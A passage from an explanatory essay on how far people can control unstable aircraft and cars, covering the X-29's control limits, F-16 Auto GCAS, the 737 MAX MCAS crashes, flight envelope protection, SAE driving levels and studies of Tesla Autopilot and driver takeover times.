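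Allen and colleagues point out that the figures are too optimistic for anyone taken by surprise. In laboratory experiments, people typically took 0.5 to 3 seconds just to detect that a system had suddenly changed its behaviour. At λ = 6 per second, a deviation grows twentyfold in half a second. So even a pilot who could hold such an aircraft steady from the start would have little chance of taking over if the computer failed in mid-flight.

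### The X-29 against that limit

Stein puts the X-29's growth rate as high as 6 per second in some conditions and compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. Gera gives a doubling time of 0.14 seconds when the air pressed hardest on the aircraft, which corresponds to a slightly lower growth rate of about 5 per second.

The growth rate also varied widely during a flight. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA paper that re-examines Stein's analysis, lists growth rates from detailed models of the X-29. The last two columns show what these rates imply, assuming the pilot has a delay of 0.2 seconds.

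| Flight condition | Growth rate λ | Doubling time | λτ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, set up for landing (Mach 0.26, 4,000 feet) | 1.5 per second | 0.46 s | 0.30 |
| Faster, at altitude (Mach 0.7, 20,000 feet) | 2.9 per second | 0.24 s | 0.57 |
| Fast and low (Mach 0.9, 8,000 feet) | 5.1 per second | 0.14 s | 1.02 |

On these numbers, the X-29's instability during the landing approach was well within human ability to control. In fast, low flight, it was at or beyond the limit for a pilot with this delay, and close to the limit for the best performers in the laboratory. A human might have kept the X-29 level for a few seconds without automatic help, but nobody could have flown a whole mission that way. Stein's judgement is that a pilot could not be expected to manage without such help, "at least for very long".

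### Why the computer has limits too

A computer reacts much faster than a person, but the parts it controls still take time to respond. Stein explains the consequences with a result by the engineer Hendrik Bode. It concerns sensitivity, S, the factor by which a control system multiplies the effect of disturbances at each frequency. A value below 1 means the system suppresses the disturbance, and a value above 1 means it makes the disturbance worse. For an aircraft with one unstable motion that grows at rate λ, any control system that stabilises it must satisfy

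∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = πλ

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero upwards. For a stable aircraft, the right-hand side is zero, so every improvement at one frequency costs an equal amount of worsening at another. For an unstable aircraft, the worsening has to exceed the improvement, by an amount that grows with λ. Stein calls the quantity in the integral "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it.

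All the dirt has to fit below what Stein calls the available bandwidth, the frequency above which real hardware stops responding predictably. The designer cannot spread the dirt thinly over higher frequencies to make it harmless, because that would require precise control at those frequencies.

Grauer writes out the result for an idealised control system that suppresses slow disturbances well, up to a frequency Ω₁, and has an available bandwidth of Ωₐ:

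peak sensitivity = exp[(πλ + Ω₁) ÷ Ωₐ]

Stein's values for the X-29 were λ = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, with the frequencies in radians per second. They give a peak of about 1.7, so the control system amplifies disturbances at some frequencies by at least 70 per cent. A stable aircraft with the same equipment could keep the peak to about 1.08. Replacing 40 with Stein's estimate of a person's available bandwidth, 10 to 15 radians per second, gives a peak between 4 and 9, which would leave almost no room for error.

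### What instability cost the X-29

Engineers usually state how close a control system is to failure as a phase margin, the extra lag the system can tolerate before its corrections start to reinforce an oscillation. The margin is expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for one complete oscillation. The standard American military requirement was 45 degrees, but Stein calculated that no design method could give the X-29 more than about 35 degrees in its worst conditions.

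In Grauer's model of fast, low flight, the phase margin is also 35 degrees. At the frequency where the margin applies, this means the aircraft could tolerate about 43 milliseconds of extra delay, compared with about 55 if it had met the requirement. The aircraft flew only because officials relaxed the requirement. Several design teams had used advanced software that hid the problem, and they argued for years over who was making a mistake. A short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown that none of them could meet the requirement.

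The designers of the X-29A gave priority to stability over handling because the aircraft was so unstable and their mathematical models of it were uncertain, according to *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* (Bosworth and Cox, 1989). Engineers later fine-tuned the controls using models corrected with flight data.

A faster processor would not have solved the problem. Stein blamed the limit of 40 radians per second on the bending of the airframe and the rate at which the computers sampled their sensors. Grauer found that the number was about right, but that the main cause was the hydraulic machinery that moved the surfaces, together with the control software. Software that anticipated the aircraft's motion had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second. Better software can therefore help up to a point, but Stein treated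 the bandwidth as a fixed property of the hardware. Grauer also considered the method too imprecise to set exact limits for a new design.

The X-59, an experimental NASA aircraft intended to make a quieter sonic boom, has the same problem. It is only about half as unstable as the X-29, with a growth rate of up to 3.1 per second, but its structure starts to bend at about half the frequency, so the control problem is not much easier. Its engineers also settled on lower requirements than the usual military ones.

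The X-29's margin was thin, but the computer had far more room for error than a person would have had. In the model of fast, low flight, its corrections could fall to 46 per cent of their normal strength or rise to 178 per cent before the aircraft became unstable. For the pilot with a delay of 0.15 seconds, who faced a slightly faster instability, the strongest workable correction was only about 17 per cent greater than the weakest.

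The team also knew how thin the margin was. Gera reports that margins measured in early flights were within 3 degrees of the predicted phase. The team calibrated its trust by checking predictions against flight data. If the data differed unexpectedly from a prediction, the team did not move on to more demanding conditions until it understood why.

### When the computer fails

The pilot of an X-29 had to decide before take-off whether to trust the software. In the air, the pilot relied on it completely, whatever they felt about it. Stein says that if it fails, "you eject or you die".

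Stein estimated that even the best electronic equipment of the time failed about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Designers therefore run several computers side by side and use the output that the majority produce. A system needs 2f + 1 computers to survive f failures, so three are enough for one failure and five for two. If each of three computers fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more will fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million.

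That figure depends heavily on the failures being independent. A design error in the software would make all three computers produce the same wrong answer. The X-29 therefore carried three analogue backups with much simpler controls. If two digital computers failed, the aircraft switched to the backups, and it could still fly after one of those failed. NASA rated the risk of total failure as equal to the risk of a mechanical failure in a conventional control system. The X-29s flew 422 research missions, and Stein records that the programme ended without incident.

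Backups do not help if the computers work as designed but the design is faulty. The Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, also had three digital computers with analogue backups. A prototype crashed while landing in February 1989, on one of its first test flights, and the pilot had minor injuries. Investigators traced the accident to growing oscillations in which the control surfaces had reached their maximum speed.

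A control system can hold an unstable aircraft steady only as long as the control surfaces can move far enough and fast enough. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, the aircraft recovered from small commands, but a command slightly larger than one that moved the surfaces at full speed sent it out of control. Engineers can design the software to move the surfaces more slowly, but by Bode's integral the aircraft then handles disturbances less well. They can also limit what the pilot can command, which gives the software some power over the pilot.

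Saab redesigned the Gripen's control software, but a second aircraft crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. Another redesign succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996. The crashes show that an aircraft can be too demanding for a particular computer program as well as for a pilot.

### Which vehicles fit the claim

Some fighters stray faster than a person can correct them reliably for a whole flight. In the narrower laboratory sense of "can correct", even the Gripen is a borderline case. Half the X-29's growth rate is about 3 per second, which a well-practised operator can manage with nothing else to do, but a fighter pilot in combat has many other tasks.

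No pilot can fly a multirotor drone without a computer either, though partly for a different reason. A small quadcopter has no tail to level it, so a slight imbalance between its rotors soon tips it over. Without software, a pilot would also have to set and keep adjusting the speed of each of its four rotors separately, which takes coordination as much as quick reactions.

Most airliners do not belong in this category. The Airbus A320 is fly-by-wire but statically stable. Stein explains that if its electronic controls failed, it could continue to cruise, and the crew could bring it down with a limited mechanical system. A complete failure just before touchdown in an automatic landing could still be catastrophic. Designers at Boeing told Stein that they did not expect to build unstable airliners unless they were supersonic, for the same reason that the X-29 was so unstable at low speed. When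 an airliner loses only part of its flight software, the crew can be left with simpler controls that people can manage.

An ordinary car is stable, but it can briefly become unstable if its rear wheels lock during hard braking. Allen and colleagues calculate a time constant of 0.24 to 0.30 seconds for this instability in a typical front-wheel-drive car, which is too fast for an inexperienced operator to control and at the limit of what a practised one can handle. In their road test, drivers ended up furthest off their heading when the brakes most strongly favoured the rear wheels. The instability comes without warning, but the driver has to cope with it for only a few seconds because the car is slowing down. Software that steadies a skidding car deals with a related problem.

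The claim about "many vehicles" is true of many individual machines, because there are so many drones, but of few kinds of vehicle that carry people. An automatic emergency brake may outperform the driver by reacting faster, but that does not mean people cannot control the car.

### Indispensable without choosing a destination

The X-29's software moved the control surfaces dozens of times a second without requiring the pilot's approval, so the pilot had no time to veto a movement. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, it would rank near the top for this task. It also easily passes the execution test for autonomy, which requires only that a machine carry out the action itself.

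On the uncertainty test, the software looks much more like an autopilot than a driverless taxi. It applied fixed equations to its sensor readings and adjusted the strength of its corrections according to a schedule that engineers had set in advance. It fails the goal test completely, because the pilot decided where to go, when to turn and whether to land, and the software worked out how to move the control surfaces to do it.

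How much people depend on a computer is therefore a poor guide to how autonomous it is. A pacemaker may keep someone alive, but it does not control how they spend the day. A driverless taxi on a quiet street does a job that any licensed driver could do, yet it must choose lanes, judge gaps and infer other people's intentions, none of which the X-29's software had to do.

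## Flight software that overrides the pilot

The X-29's computer calculated how to carry out the pilot's commands. Two later systems move an aircraft's controls when the pilot has given no command, or has commanded the opposite. One pulls F-16 fighters out of dives and has saved about a dozen pilots. The other repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which crashed, killing 346 people.

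### How Auto GCAS recovers an F-16

A fighter pilot can pass out in a hard turn because the g-force drains blood from the brain, or can lose track of which way is up. Either can lead to what the Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot avoid it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service in 2014.

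Older collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why warnings were not enough. They are prone to false alarms, which make pilots trust them less. A pilot who notices a warning may still misread it or fly the wrong escape maneuver, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond at all.

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position and motion with a digital map of the terrain and a model of how an F-16 handles. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. While that path clears the ground by a safe margin, the software does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, with the wings producing a force of five times the aircraft's weight. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

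The pilot can override a recovery, add to it, or switch the whole system off. In one case Lockheed describes, a student who had passed out woke up during the recovery and pulled harder.

Two arrowheads on the pilot's display, called chevrons, move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the software will act. This warning makes Auto GCAS similar to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless the person stops it. Acting without a response is a weakness when the person is merely distracted, but the designers wanted the software to do this when a pilot is unconscious.

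The system's designers ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Surprisingly for a safety device, its main purpose comes last. If the rules conflict, the system should miss a crash it might have prevented rather than take the controls from a pilot who did not need help. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when a collision requires it. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

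### Why it waits so long

To find out when a recovery would annoy a pilot, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Previous projects had defined an unnecessary recovery by height above the ground, but this one used time. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between when pilots would stop objecting to a recovery and the last moment when a recovery would work.

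A real dive shows how short these intervals are. The online encyclopedia article *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes an F-16 pilot who passed out during an 8.1-g manoeuvre. The aircraft dived for 20 seconds before the software took over. By then it was flying at 335 metres a second with its nose almost 55 degrees below the horizon. At that speed and angle, an aircraft descends about 274 metres every second.

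If the speed stays constant, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is

height lost = (v² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the strength of the pull in g, and γ is the dive angle. The formula follows from two rates. The aircraft descends at v sin γ, while the pull reduces the dive angle at g(n − cos γ) ÷ v.

A 5-g pull out of this dive uses about 1,160 metres of altitude. If rolling level and building up the pull take another second, the aircraft loses a further 274 metres, so the recovery has to start at least 1,430 metres above flat ground.

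| Recovery starts | Height at the start | Clearance at the lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds before the last chance | 2,260 m | 820 m |
| 1 second before | 1,710 m | 270 m |
| At the last chance | 1,430 m | none |
| 1 second too late | 1,160 m | crash |

A cautious pilot might start pulling up three seconds before the last chance to avoid the ground, because people cannot judge their height and speed exactly in a steep dive. Software that also started at three seconds would take over from a competent pilot who meant to pull up at two. If it waits until one second before, almost any alert pilot will already have acted. Waiting therefore separates the pilots who need help from those who don't, without the software having to detect whether anyone is conscious. But it leaves little margin for error, since acting a second or two later would destroy the aircraft.

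### Counting the saves

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the software, so people with the same records can disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports on three incidents in the F-22. The aircraft has a simpler version of the system, which enforces a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three incidents as saves, while Lockheed counts only one. In that one, a disoriented pilot over Alaska had banked the aircraft to 135 degrees, halfway between on its side and upside down, and was diving at about 600 miles an hour when the software pulled it up. In one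 of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft.

### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

The psychologist Joseph Lyons recalls in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots "did not really like" the system at first. Lyons and colleagues began by studying 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who completed an online survey about their attitudes and then gave interviews of 20 minutes to an hour.

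These pilots cared most that the system did not interrupt them needlessly. They also trusted it because they had seen it work in tests, the chevrons let them anticipate it, and it flew the 5-g pull-up they had learned in training. But test pilots are unusual users. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) attribute the project's success partly to how closely the engineers and test pilots agreed in outlook. A pilot who joins a squadron years later has no such connection with the engineers.

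The larger study followed ordinary F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises its three rounds of surveys and interviews.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust | Varied widely, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high, universal |

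In the first year many pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. An early save raised trust, as did the high standing of the people who had tested the system. In the second year, a video of the student's recovery spread through the squadrons, and Lyons calls that save the tipping point. Training also began to include a related function that flies a recovery at the pilot's request, so pilots could feel the manoeuvre without getting into danger.

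Even in the third year, about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation. Their trust must have rested largely on training, the chevrons and what other pilots told them. Such trust can still be reasonable, since nobody should have to nearly crash before trusting a safety device. But a dramatic video of one successful recovery can make people trust the device more than a single recovery justifies.

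The system also kept making some unneeded recoveries. Pilots worried about a new cause of them in the second year, but trust rose in the third. Lyons reports that by then pilots understood the problem, could predict it and knew a fix was coming. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw a model err mostly abandoned it, but nobody told them why it had erred or whether it would improve. An explanation of the error may have kept the pilots' trust from collapsing.

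The study cannot show how much each of these factors contributed. Engineers used its results to improve the system while the study was still running, so the software became more trustworthy as trust in it grew. The study had no comparison group, and fewer people took part each year. Records of how often pilots left the system on would be better evidence of reliance than interviews about their attitudes.

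Very high trust brings a different danger. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots who believed the system would always save them might fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help them do so by showing how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets). This may have made strafing safer by giving pilots a better sense of the ground, or encouraged them to cut their safety margins. Comparing crash and activation rates for strafing runs before and after pilots began using the chevrons this way would help show which happened.

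### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the air at a steep angle, the engine casings produce lift that helps push the nose up. The pilot then needs less force on the control column to raise the nose further, which makes it easier to stall by accident. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessor so that airlines would not have to train their existing 737 pilots in simulators.

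The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was Boeing's solution. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, it tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In an early design it could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, a movement that took just under ten seconds.

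The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor read too high, the software would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If each activation moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moved it back by only 1.5, four activations would leave it 4 degrees from where it started.

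Pulling back on the column stopped unwanted movement of the stabiliser on older 737s. Boeing had to remove that safeguard for MCAS, because a pilot who is raising the nose too far is pulling back. To stop MCAS for good, pilots instead had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and then move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The US House transportation committee found in its 2020 investigation that Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to agree to this, and the FAA did. Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know the cause of a fault if they could recognise its effect, since they already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't. But the committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator and had judged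 the result catastrophic.

### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. In its final report (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the fault to a second-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before the crash.

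The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault. They used the cutout switches and reached Jakarta, but did not record everything that happened, so the next crew did not know what to expect. On the final flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The committee listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the missing information in the manual, poor maintenance and the crew's difficulty managing many alerts at once.

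One bad sensor triggered MCAS, set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the moving stabiliser without reproducing these other alerts. The assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem was therefore based on an easier situation than the one the crews faced.

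Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The crew used the cutout switches, but could not turn the wheel by hand because the air was pressing too hard on the tail. They restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Official investigators disagree about how much human error contributed to this crash. In their 2022 final report, Ethiopia's investigators blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that they had said too little about the crew. The crew had left the engines near take-off power, and the aircraft gained so much speed that the trim wheel became very hard to turn. Both accounts can be right. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing's design required the crew to diagnose the fault and respond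 correctly within minutes, close to the ground and amid false alarms.

### What Boeing changed

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made three changes to MCAS that were directly relevant to the crashes.

| Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|
| Used one sensor | Compares both and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
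| Could activate again and again | Activates once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Could overpower the control column | Always leaves the pilot enough control to level the aircraft with the column alone |

Boeing also ensured that an alert tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. It had intended to include this alert on every MAX, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display. The FAA required changes to the wiring and emergency procedures, and pilots now train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

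The revision brings MCAS close to the order of priorities that the Auto GCAS team used from the start. When the sensors disagree, the software does not perform its function, so that it cannot do harm.

### Whether the 737 pilots trusted MCAS

Before the Lion Air crash, most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. If trust is an attitude, those pilots did not trust MCAS, because nobody can have an attitude towards something they have never heard of. They still depended on it, since their safety required it to work properly.

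One could reply that people often trust a whole without knowing its parts. A driver can trust a bridge without thinking about its bolts, and a 737 pilot who trusts the aircraft, Boeing and the FAA has arguably extended that trust to everything inside the plane. People use most technology this way, and an airline could not operate if its pilots had to approve every line of code.

But pilots who trust the aircraft as a whole cannot adjust that trust to how well one part works. Pilots could learn when Auto GCAS would act by watching the chevrons, hear about its mistakes and switch it off if they didn't trust it. 737 pilots had no way to become warier of MCAS. If it had worked perfectly for years, they would have noticed only that the aircraft felt like the old one. Drivers can also trust a bridge's bolts more safely because they never have to take over when a bolt fails. Boeing's safety case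 relied on pilots to take over when MCAS failed, so they needed to know that it existed.

The Ethiopian crew, by contrast, could have known about MCAS from a bulletin, but reading about the system is a poor substitute for having felt it act. F-16 pilots had practised the recovery that Auto GCAS would fly, whereas airlines had not trained 737 pilots in a simulator to handle an MCAS failure.

### Should software have the last word?

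Pilots could in principle overrule both systems, because an F-16 pilot can override a recovery and a 737 pilot could cut off the stabiliser's motor. Some airliners go further with flight envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, angle and g-force. On an Airbus A320 working normally, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the steepest safe climb but cannot stall the wings or exceed 2.5 g. On a Boeing 777, by contrast, a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past the limits.

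The argument for a firm limit is that pilots make their worst mistakes when they are startled or disoriented, and being able to override the limit doesn't help a pilot who is wrong about what the aircraft is doing. A firm limit also lets a pilot who has to avoid another aircraft pull as hard as possible at once, without feeling for the edge of a stall. Auto GCAS offers some support for letting software act on its own, since it has prevented the kind of crash that warnings had failed to prevent.

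Opponents point to emergencies that the designers did not foresee. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control over the Pacific and recovered from the dive only after pulling about 5 g, twice what the A320's software allows. But that software also limits how far the aircraft can roll, so it might have prevented the dive.

A 2008 Qantas flight is a harder case for supporters of firm limits. The Airbus A330 twice pitched down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three data units had sent false angle-of-attack readings, and that the flight control software had failed to filter them out. More sensors would have helped MCAS, but this aircraft had them and its software still acted on bad data. Designers of firm limits have to be confident that the software can detect false data.

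Letting pilots disable the software protects them against that kind of fault, but it also removes the protection against a pilot who means to crash. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The A320's limits did not prevent this because a steady descent breaks none of them. A ground-avoidance system might have prevented the crash, but only if the co-pilot could not switch it off. No crew could then have switched it off if it failed.

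Auto GCAS largely avoids this dilemma when a pilot has passed out, because an unconscious pilot cannot override it by mistake. A disoriented pilot is a harder case, because they can still override the software and may be certain that it is steering the aircraft the wrong way.

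## Cars, from driver assistance to driverless taxis

Ordinary cars also contain software that acts without a command from the driver. One common system brakes each wheel separately, which a driver cannot do, and another reacts sooner than a person can.

### Brakes that work without the driver

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the two differ too much, the car has started to skid, and the software brakes individual wheels to correct it. If the rear slides outwards in a left-hand bend, the car is rotating too far to the left, so the software brakes the front right wheel, and the drag on that side turns the car back. If the front slides wide instead, the software brakes the rear left wheel to tighten the turn.

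Stability control can brake a single wheel, which even a racing driver could not do in an ordinary car because the pedal brakes all four at once. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, required the system on all new cars from the 2012 model year. In its 2007 rule, the regulator estimated that stability control would prevent 34 per cent of single-vehicle crashes for cars and 59 per cent for sport utility vehicles. It expected the system to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it.

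Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to detect an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 27.8 metres every second. A surprised driver might need 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, while software might need 0.2 seconds. The table compares the driver and the software when a stationary car appears 60 metres ahead, assuming the brakes reduce speed by 8 metres per second every second, which is realistic on a dry road.

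| | Driver (1.5 s) | Software (0.2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 42 m | 6 m |
| Distance needed to brake to a stop | 48 m | 48 m |
| Total stopping distance | 90 m | 54 m |
| Result | Hits the car at 79 km/h | Stops 6 m short |

The driver brakes just as hard as the software, but the car has already travelled 42 of the 60 metres before the driver starts braking. In practice, the software's advantage is often smaller, because an alert driver may see traffic bunching up well ahead and slow down before there is an emergency. Designers also face the problem that the Auto GCAS team had with fighter pilots, because a brake that acts as early as possible will sometimes stop the car for no good reason.

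When NHTSA tightened its requirements for emergency braking in 2024, it estimated they would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. That is far fewer lives than it had expected stability control to save, partly because most new cars already had some form of emergency braking. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, estimates that emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which the equipped car runs into the one in front. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so emergency braking would prevent roughly an eighth of the total.

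### The six levels

Both systems act for a moment and then leave the driving to the person. Other systems drive for minutes or hours, and the engineering organisation SAE International classifies them in its six-level standard, J3016.

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person, while the car either steers or controls speed | Person | Person |
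| 2 | Car steers and controls speed | Person | Person, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Car, in certain conditions | Car | Person, when the car signals |
| 4 | Car, in certain conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, anywhere a person could drive | Car | Car |

Cars with Level 3 systems are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund.

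Stability control and emergency braking are Level 0 in J3016, because its higher levels cover only systems that drive continuously. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, an emergency brake would rank near the top, since it acts without approval. The rankings differ because J3016 describes how people and software divide the whole job of driving, not who approves a single action.

J3016 advises against the word "autonomous", partly because people have come to use it as a synonym for "automated" and partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. In a version of the goal test, the standard also points out that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced car follows algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

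Critics object that the numbered levels suggest Level 3 must be better than Level 2. But Level 3 lets people stop watching and still expects them to take over, which may be harder than watching all the time. Level 2 is also very broad. It includes both a car that stays in its lane on a motorway and one that can handle most of a trip across a city, as long as a person has to supervise.

Another objection is that a system's level depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. If a company requires drivers to watch the road, the system stays at Level 2 no matter how well it drives or how little its drivers watch. J3016 therefore defines a person's responsibilities without showing whether people can carry them out. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, prefers categories based on whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

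### Supervising a Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. A more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also makes turns and drives on city streets. Both are Level 2, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene.

NHTSA investigated Autopilot for almost three years and reviewed 956 reported crashes. In about half, it lacked enough data or found that Autopilot played no relevant part. Of the other 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Another 145 happened on slippery roads, and 111 happened after drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

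Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of them it had been visible for at least five seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 139 metres in five seconds, and the surprised driver in the table needed only 90 metres to stop. These drivers probably crashed more because they failed to look, or failed to realise that they had to act, than because they reacted too slowly.

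In 2024, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a product as permissive as Autopilot. It also criticised the product's name for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, but crashes continued, and NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. The 2024 findings are good evidence that some drivers overtrusted Autopilot. They do not show whether it caused more crashes than it prevented, because the investigators studied crashes but not trips that ended safely.

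In August 2025, a Florida jury considered one such crash, which Jalopnik describes in *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. George McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone while driving a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

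McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake. Tesla blamed McGee entirely and pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million, mostly to punish the company.

A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In August, a manufacturers' association told the appeals court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, as Kang reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026). The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot and that the car was defective, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't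 Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

McGee chose to look away from the road, and a company cannot prevent every misuse. But Tesla could foresee that a system called Autopilot, which worked well most of the time, would lead some drivers to look away.

A Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A driver who presses the wrong pedal, like a disoriented fighter pilot, can override software that might have been right.

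### How fast drivers take back control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly people take back control from an automated car. They took 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 75 metres. People were faster in urgent situations and slower if they were holding a phone or tablet.

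Drivers take longer to take back control when there is no emergency. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study of 26 drivers. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. Carmakers who design for the median would give half their drivers too little time, and the slowest driver in the study took almost 26 seconds.

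Drivers may also hold the wheel without yet driving well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after switching from automated to manual driving.

Most of these experiments resemble Level 3, because the car tells the driver to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no signal and has to notice the failure before taking over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment on this situation. Drivers supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour, until an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

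Some of those drivers may have assumed that nothing dangerous could happen on a test track. Even so, the result is a problem for systems that check only whether drivers are looking ahead, because these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

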